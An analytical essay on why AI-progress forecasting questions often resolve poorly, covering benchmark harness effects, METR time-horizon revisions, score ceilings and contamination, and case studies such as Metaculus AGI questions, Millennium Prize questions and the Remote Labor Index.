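Wave 8 used a clearer format for its AGI question. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists. The majority threshold makes it clear that the answer is a probability rather than a share of votes. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

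The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen. Panelists then gave dates assuming it would, so readers have to treat those dates as conditional.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes this as a median forecast of 2050. But multiplying the median answers gives a 40% chance by then, and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Both figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. A footnote in the report describes the standard as "top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile in the main text.

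Forecasters predict the year in which a majority agrees that a system meets the definition, which could be well after one first does. It is also unclear who the voters would be. LEAP began as a three-year project, and few of its current members will be available in the 2090s. A question with a window this long needs a rule for replacing panelists, or a successor organization that can appoint them.

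In recent waves, scoring other questions also depends on whether the slow or the rapid scenario comes true. In Wave 9, the median expert forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI should publish its 2026 figure long before 2030, but nobody will know which of the two forecasts to score until someone decides which scenario came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* uses the same approach for life expectancy, economic growth and deaths from disease.

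## Whether benchmarks can serve as the measuring stick

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Most forecasting questions about AI use a benchmark score to decide the outcome, because then no panel has to judge what happened. But a score depends on much more than the AI model. If the question doesn't specify the other test conditions, the same model can score above the threshold under some conditions and below it under others.

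### What goes into a score

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test and manage what it remembers. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations.

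| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

A question with a 90% threshold would resolve "no" with the standard harness and "yes" with the Provider Adapter. Both results are legitimate, and ARC Prize now reports both. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it.

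Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. OpenAI got 38.3% from Sol with two extra settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that general-purpose settings open to all users are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. A question writer could adopt that rule.

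Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, expresses the general point as a formula:

score = h(θ; b, v, p, r, j) + error

Here θ is the model's ability on the date of the test, b the benchmark, v its version, p the prompting or agent setup, r the computing budget, and j the judge or scoring procedure. A change in any of them can change the score. For example, the testing company Artificial Analysis reports that Astra scored 68.5% on a set of office tasks with partial credit but fully completed only 41.6% of them. A forecasting question with a 50% threshold therefore needs to specify which of these figures counts.

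### What Costa's audit found

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data. The audit covers 62 AI systems through August 12, 2026.

Forecasters often relate an AI system's ability to the computing power used to train it, then extrapolate. For METR's time horizon, this requires systems with both a measured horizon and a compute estimate, and Costa found only seven. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but METR had measured none of them. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but most of their developers don't disclose enough to estimate compute. No closed system from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate, so the trend would be fitted only to older models.

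METR's current testing program produced 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. If METR's tasks favor some kinds of system, all 52 results share that bias, so they aren't independent evidence. But Costa chose the 62 systems partly to study the link between compute and ability, so the 73% doesn't apply to AI testing in general.

### When the scale changes

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, replaced its original set of tasks in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The same models then had different time horizons:

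| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

If every horizon had changed by the same percentage, a question writer could convert an old threshold with a single multiplication. Costa tested whether the change was uniform by fitting a line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons of seven systems. A constant percentage change would give a slope of 1. The estimate was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old scale corresponds to multiplying by 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one.

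Suppose a question written in 2025 has a threshold of 8 hours. The two scales roughly agree at one hour, and 8 hours is three doublings above that, so the equivalent on the new scale is 2^(3 × 1.206), or about 12 hours. The ends of Costa's interval give 8.4 and 18 hours. If the administrators keep the 8-hour threshold but use the new scale, the question becomes easier than its author intended and would resolve about 12 weeks too early, at METR's new estimate of one doubling every 131 days. A threshold of a few minutes would become harder to reach.

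The conversion is rough. No model had reached 8 hours on the old scale, and Opus 4.5, which came closest, rose by only 11%, while the line implies 38%. Costa estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. Question writers therefore need to name the benchmark version and specify what happens if the evaluator retires it.

The scale can also change without a new version. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its time horizon estimates for recent models. The correction lowered those estimates by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

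### How precise a time horizon is

METR has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a skilled human needs, the estimated chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR published a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the larger set of tasks, it narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours.

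The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In one model, they let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve shared by all the systems. In a fuller model, they also estimated each task's own difficulty from how the systems did on it. They then repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results for those families. Both models predicted better than a straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual systems the difference was too small to be sure of.

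The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

The choice of curve made little difference for the strongest systems in this study, so its findings don't overturn METR's recent results. But nobody knows the curve's shape for tasks longer than those METR has. If it is flat between, say, 30 and 120 hours, a slightly better model's horizon could skip several answer bins. If it is steep there, the horizon could appear to stall while models keep improving.

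Narrow bins make little sense with this much uncertainty. METR says its confidence intervals have typically extended about a factor of two in each direction. Suppose a system's true horizon lies in the middle of a bin, and someone measures it with a fresh set of similar tasks. If the measurement error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the result would land in that bin 67% of the time if the bin spans a full doubling, 38% if it spans half a doubling, and 19% if it spans a quarter. Results vary less when the same 228 tasks are reused, but a forecaster choosing between narrow bins is then mostly predicting the quirks of those tasks.

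A better model can get a worse score. When METR's analyst counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. A forecasting question should therefore specify the success rate, and a question about reliability shouldn't use the 50% horizon.

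In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR is more confident in the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six to seven months, because the measurements span several orders of magnitude. It also warns against applying the horizon to other work. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while much real work depends on knowing a project and its people.

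METR's time-horizon measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026 (interval 8.5 to 55 hours), but that only five tasks were that long. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the page should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models. By October, Nguyen and Fithian described the series as having ended with Mythos in May. A question about a 40-hour horizon could therefore expire as "no" simply because nobody had enough long tasks to measure one.

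### Scores near the maximum

Percentage scores have a ceiling too. In October 2026, 755 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of 96.5% for the highest score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different hidden rule. The quartiles were 94.4% and 98.3%. The best models were already close to 100%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a verified score of 90.4% in July.

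If this question had ten-point bins, nearly all the probability would be in the top bin. Narrower bins would spread it out again, but we would learn little about AI from them. ARC Prize verifies scores on a set of 120 puzzles, so each puzzle is worth about 0.8 points, and the gap between the quartiles is less than five puzzles. A system slightly better than Opus 5 and one far beyond any human could both score 97%.

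Errors in the test lower the ceiling further. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores 97%, and a system that scores 100% probably had access to the key. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are ambiguous by design, though test takers get two attempts. Errors make high reliability especially hard to measure. METR notes that if faulty tasks kept every model's success rate at 98%, the models' estimated horizons for 99% success would be zero.

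Question writers tend to underestimate how soon scores on a test will reach the ceiling. LEAP asked about FrontierMath scores as far ahead as 2031, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* already reports 98% on the hardest tier. For a test like this, asking when a score will first pass 90% is usually more informative than asking what the best score will be in five years.

### Training for the test and choosing what to report

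A model can also score well because it was trained on the tasks, a problem called contamination. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of public optimization problems, a type of task that Opus 4.6 seems to do well in general. METR's analyst thinks the scores look legitimate and suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change a horizon. So a gap between public and private scores is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove contamination.

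Developers can also train for a test without seeing it. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post, notes that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that drove much of that year's trend. Training on a few similar types of task could raise a model's horizon considerably. The model would really have improved at those tasks, but not necessarily at software work in general.

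Developers decide which results to publish, and sometimes revise them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found several changed figures. According to The Next Web's summary, Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by 5:20 that afternoon, and later 4.2% again. The answer to a question about whether OpenAI would report a rate below 3% would have depended on when the administrator looked. Some changes favored Anthropic's models, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run.

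That variation lets developers rerun a test and report the best score. If scores on repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five is on average 2.3 points higher than a single run. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for a company rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Question writers can reduce the problem by specifying who runs the test and how many runs count.

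### Better yardsticks

A careful writer can fix most of these details for a question about next year. But over five or ten years the test will probably fall out of use, so the writer needs a measure that can outlast it.

**Composite indices** combine many tests. Nguyen and Fithian describe Epoch AI's Capabilities Index as a major alternative to time horizons. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test takers. Models given different tests can then be compared through other models given both. Harder tests can extend the scale upward, so it need not have a ceiling. But its units have no everyday meaning, so a threshold is harder to interpret than "a task that takes a person eight hours". Costa cites simulations in which such methods became unstable when the models were few and similar.

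Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is simpler, a weighted average of test results, but its scale changes often. A new version in January 2026 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. At the start of September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61. Within days, after two more revisions, both stood at 53. Metaculus had a question on the highest score on August 31, just before those revisions. If the date had been ten days later, the top score could have been 13 points lower with the same models. By November, the index was at version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis. A long-range question about the index needs either a frozen version that someone will keep running or a rule for converting scores between versions.

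**Held-out tests** keep the tasks or answers private, so developers can't train on published answers. In its early September revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of such tests to 40% to make its index harder to game. But to test a commercial model, the evaluator usually has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk of leaks. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for errors.

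**Fixed budgets** stop developers from raising their scores by spending more on computing. In ARC Prize's public competition, entrants have $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. ARC Prize reports that in late 2025 the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, while the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) used the competition's public leaderboard on a single date, which fixed the source, budget and timing. But a budget can keep a question from measuring what a system could do with more money, and a fixed dollar limit gets easier to meet as computing becomes cheaper. A budget also doesn't replace a rule about harnesses, since Astra's 99.9% cost less than its 62.7%.

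When independent evaluators run a benchmark, the developer no longer chooses which run to publish. Scores can differ widely depending on whether they are independently verified. In late July 2026, the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2%. Five days after ARC Prize published that score, an outside team's system appeared on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* with 100% on the public demonstration games. A question about "the highest score on ARC-AGI-3" could have resolved to either figure. But evaluators have limited capacity and depend on funding. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which did very well on the test.

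**Measures of paid work** come closest to what people usually want to know, but they don't automatically give a scale of difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, according to METR's January note. Costa adds that field studies of AI at work are realistic but make it hard to credit the result to a particular model. Tests built from complete freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, avoid some of that difficulty by giving a specific AI agent the whole job. Someone still has to decide whether a client would accept the work, so a question that uses such a test has to specify the judging standard as carefully as the threshold.

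## AI milestone questions that came apart from their meaning

Even when a question names the benchmark, the version and the harness, its answer can mislead anyone who reads only the title. This has happened with several well-known AI questions. Usually, AI did something at least as hard as the question's author had in mind, but the question stayed open because of a clause that had little to do with AI.

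### How questions fail

*Best practices for question writing*, a 2019 guide to writing questions about technical subjects such as AI, sorts the ways questions fail into types, four of which cover most of the cases below.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A key term has several meanings | "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge" |
| Underspecification | The criteria don't cover a possible outcome | A study finds that software transcribes speech better than people in some settings and worse in most |
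| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but not the intention | The US government nationalizes Ford to make cars, and Ford happens to own an AI lab |
| Trivial pathway | The answer depends mainly on something unrelated to the subject | A superhuman player of the game Angry Birds appears only if someone with money and skill bothers to build one |

The guide also warns about badly chosen thresholds. AI might be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before it can do 100%, if the last job left is an obscure one.

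Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a question "misaligned" when its literal wording diverges from its intended meaning. One example is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract settled as "no" because it required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to comment.

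Gil points out that a gap between a question's wording and its intended meaning can hurt either the asker or the forecasters. Forecasters who anticipate the gap follow the wording, so the asker gets the answer to a different question. If they don't anticipate it, the asker gets useful forecasts but the forecasters get bad scores.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to do four things, which the question describes as easy for a typical college-educated person:

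- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with people and a machine and try to tell them apart. The test must be of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
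- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A companion question about the first "general" AI system has harder criteria. These include passing a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, scoring highly on the MMLU exams and on APPS, and using a robot to assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast for the weaker system was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year later January 2026. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* reports that it was October 18, 2025 at one point. The October 2025 and January 2026 dates both passed without a resolution. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives the medians for November 2025, and a Metaculus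 listing gives them for October 2026.

| Question | Median in November 2025 | Median in October 2026 | Middle half of the forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 21, 2027 | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | July 31, 2032 | November 8, 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

In those eleven months, AI went from winning student competitions to solving famous open problems in mathematics, yet the median forecast for the weaker system moved by only seven weeks. Forecasters were probably predicting whether anyone would run the tests, since it is hard to believe they still thought SAT math was the obstacle.

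The strongest models could have trouble qualifying for reasons unrelated to ability. Developers rarely disclose their training data in detail, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably been trained on more than ten SAT exams. Commercial chatbots are also easy to identify in a Turing test because they refuse certain requests and usually say they are AI. Someone would have to build a version that pretends to be human, and the same system would have to learn an old video game under conditions that few developers care about.

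This is the trivial pathway from the Angry Birds example, and having more conditions makes it worse. Suppose a capable system already exists, but nobody has run three of the tests on it. If each test has an independent 50% chance of being run in any given year, and all three must be run in the same year, the chance of that happening is 12.5% a year. The question would then have a 51% chance of still being open after five years.

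The missed dates of 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence that forecasters overestimated how quickly AI would improve, because they may instead have misjudged people's interest in the test.

The general AI question has ways around this. According to the text on Manifold, it can resolve through a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judgment comes later. If forecasters expect the same rule for the weaker system, this could explain why they put a quarter of their probability on dates before September 23, 2026, all of which had already passed. Some may also have neglected to update their forecasts.

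Early critics worried that Metaculus's general AI question was too easy to satisfy. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that whatever system resolved the question would not deserve the name AGI. That could still happen. A list of separate tests can be too easy to define general intelligence and still be too much trouble for anyone to complete.

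### Turing tests without a host

The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal, which was for passing a text-only Turing test. Metaculus nevertheless opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) in September 2021. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, before Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" about a month later. Checking that the contest was still running before opening the question would have prevented this.

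A more popular question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters. By December 2024, it had closed with a community prediction of 60% and was waiting to be resolved. Metaculus had by then clarified the silver standard for the weakly general AI question. Past Loebner judges had asked Winograd-style questions, so the administrators took the standard to mean a test by reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. This reading is sensible, but earlier forecasters may have had an easier test in mind.

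The difference matters because AI has passed easier tests. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute conversations, participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Traders discussed the result on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a much longer test. One asked how often a system would have to succeed to pass "reliably". Another noticed that the page's headline showed "2031 expected" although the years up to 2029 had 62% of the probability. The headline was a weighted average, which a few distant years can make much later than the median.

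Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) removes most of the ambiguity. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and human participants must all be experts on how current AI systems fail, and they must all try to make the AI lose. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

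That rule is precise but more lenient than it sounds. With five human participants, judges who guessed would pick the AI as the likeliest machine one time in six. The AI passes if half of the judges pick a human instead, so it can pass even when the other half identify it correctly, three times the rate expected from guessing.

In October 2025, the median forecast for this test was May 2029. It still needs a host, who would have to recruit experts for hours of conversation. Metaculus also asked how many years after the silver test someone would develop AGI, and the median forecast was 1.3 years. Nobody can measure that interval without an agreed date for the silver test.

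### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture. That summer, LEAP asked its panelists whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the others. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave about 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

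AI solved two of the problems within about a year. In late August 2026, OpenAI set around 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took less than 88 hours to prove that the equations sometimes break down. For this problem, the Clay Institute's rules accept either a proof that the equations sometimes break down or a proof that they never do.

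On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, two organizations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

Most readers of LEAP's headline question would say that the answer is now "yes". The criteria, which Murphy and colleagues print in full, are much more demanding:

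- The question resolves through "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found", where CMI is the Clay Institute. The solver can be an AI or people who testify to substantial AI assistance.
- Assistance is substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".
- If there are no credible reports, the answer is "no".

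**Human guidance** probably doesn't disqualify the Riemann proof, because LEAP's question allows for assistance. In Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), the number theorist Alpöge says he had been planning for the problem since his student days and steered the work toward the right setting. By his account, Claude then supplied the step he expects to astonish mathematicians, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

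A panel would very likely call Claude's part original and important. The clause "could not have been produced without the AI" is harder to judge, because it could mean that Alpöge could not have found the proof without Claude or that nobody could have. International Business Times mentions a rival human proof announced on the same day. If that proof turned out to be right, a panelist who took the clause literally would have a reason to vote "no". LEAP respondents with high forecasts had already tended to count any meaningful speedup, while those with low forecasts read the clause more strictly.

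The Clay Institute's report is the larger obstacle. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance", which does not confirm that the problem is solved. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved hours later. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Bridson said in December that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

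It is unclear what would count as a report. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP co-author Dan Mayland assumes that the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a problem solved only when a solution meets its conditions for the prize. But the LEAP criteria don't mention those conditions. On a looser reading, a brief statement from Bridson could resolve the question at any time. He seems unlikely to make one, because the Clay institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) say that no affiliated body will accept requests to recognize a solution's status.

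If Mayland is right, the waiting rule almost settles the outcome for the earliest deadline, the end of 2027. A solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance. To qualify in time, it had to be published by the end of 2025, before either AI proof existed.

The outcome is less certain for the later deadlines. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, not a journal article, so the two-year wait may not have started. The institute can relax its publishing requirements if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct. Even then, it could not appoint a committee to examine a solution published in early 2027 until early 2029, less than two years before the 2030 deadline. The Poincaré prize came more than seven years after the solution's publication, and the same delay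 here would mean a decision in 2034, in time only for the 2040 deadline.

Mayland noticed the rule and gave only 2% for 2027, although his forecasts of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 were well above the median expert's. He called finding such a detail "super satisfying" because it let him give a near-certain forecast. If the 2027 question resolves "no", his Brier score will be 0.0008, and someone who said 10% will score 0.02 (lower is better). If the question had been about the mathematics, they would have scored 1.92 and 1.62, so the 10% forecast would have scored better.

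Mayland did what a good forecaster should, but readers can learn almost nothing about AI from his 2%. This is the case Gil describes in which the person who asked the question loses out. The panel's median is even harder to interpret because some respondents forecast the mathematics and others forecast the prize. Many of those with low forecasts said that the waiting rule made both 2027 and 2030 almost impossible.

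Other questions about the same achievement have different obstacles.

- Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* stood at 40% around the end of 2024. The answer may depend on Navier-Stokes, where Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumors among mathematicians about the proof's origins. OpenAI denied all the allegations.
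- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 18 forecasters had a median of August 2035. Alpöge's guidance could rule out the Riemann proof.
- Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 8% to a collaboration between people and AI, 3% to AI, 3% to people alone and 86% to no proof. It requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal.

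Manifold's question could therefore resolve as "no proof" even though a computer has checked every step. Peer review was a reasonable test when journals were the usual way to establish that a proof was right. For a proof of this length, the Lean check is stronger evidence than a referee's opinion. The question's author could have required acceptance by either a journal or an established proof checker.

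### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Questions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, had narrower wording and fared better. The contest has new problems every year, fixed time limits and a published score for a gold medal. Still, small differences in the conditions led to different answers.

The IMO Grand Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2019, required an AI to write its proofs in a language a computer could check. The AI had the same time as the students, 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, and its developers had to release it as open-source software before the contest began.

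In 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the challenge to record a disagreement about the speed of AI progress. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Yudkowsky objected to the open-source rule because it could prevent a "yes" even if an AI had the ability. When Christiano wrote up the terms in 2022, he kept the time limits but left out the open-source rule.

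At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. One more point would have been enough for a question with no time limit, but not for Christiano's, which had one. In 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, within the students' time limits. That met Christiano's terms but not the Grand Challenge's, because the models were closed and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

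Requiring the language model to be publicly available also changes the date. The median Metaculus forecast for when such a model would win gold was July 19, 2026, a year after the closed models' results.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025. To avoid arguing later about which problem was hardest, he set a rule in advance. It would usually be problem 6, but problem 3 would replace it in certain cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This happened in 2024. DeepMind solved problem 6, which it called the hardest in the competition, but failed on problem 3, so its success didn't count under the rule. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics and neither company's model solved it.

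The rule may have picked the wrong problem in 2024, since difficulty is partly a matter of opinion. But it prevented anyone from choosing the problem after seeing what the AI had solved.

### Five pictures

A bet by Scott Alexander, author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how even a small, careful test can lead to an argument. In 2022, image generators often mixed up the parts of a complicated scene. They might put the requested top hat on the man instead of the cat. Alexander bet a reader $100 that the best model available on June 1, 2025 would do much better.

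They agreed on five prompts, such as pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The model would make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

In September 2022, three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate images of people, so the prompts used robots instead. Many readers objected that the pictures still weren't right. A data-labeling company had its professional raters review them, and the raters agreed with the critics. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

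The bet's terms were underspecified because they didn't say whether robots could stand in for people. "Correct in every detail" also left room for disagreement, for example over whether a smudge near a fox's mouth was lipstick. The bet was about the best model on a particular date, and it had no procedure for claiming victory early, although an earlier success would have made the final result almost certain.

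In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five scenes right, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had won. The bet was easy to settle because it had a named judge and a full set of prompts.

The bet's threshold was lower than it may appear. A model that gets a scene right in 15% of its images has an 80% chance of at least one success in ten tries. If all five prompts were equally hard, that model would win the bet about 94% of the time. For a question about whether people could rely on an image generator, the resolution would have to depend on how many of the ten images were right.

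## One AI milestone turned into a set of questions

"When will AI agents complete paid freelance projects as well as professionals?" is a loose question that many people care about. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or design software. In October 2025, the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the AI testing company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of how well agents complete freelance projects.

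### How the index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the job platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include architectural plans, animated videos, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

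An agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the **automation rate**, is the percentage of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy to reach because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

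### The latest scores and who ran them

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in July 2026, with a score of 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety ran the agents and Scale AI handled the human judging, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported much higher scores for newer models.

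| System | Score | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
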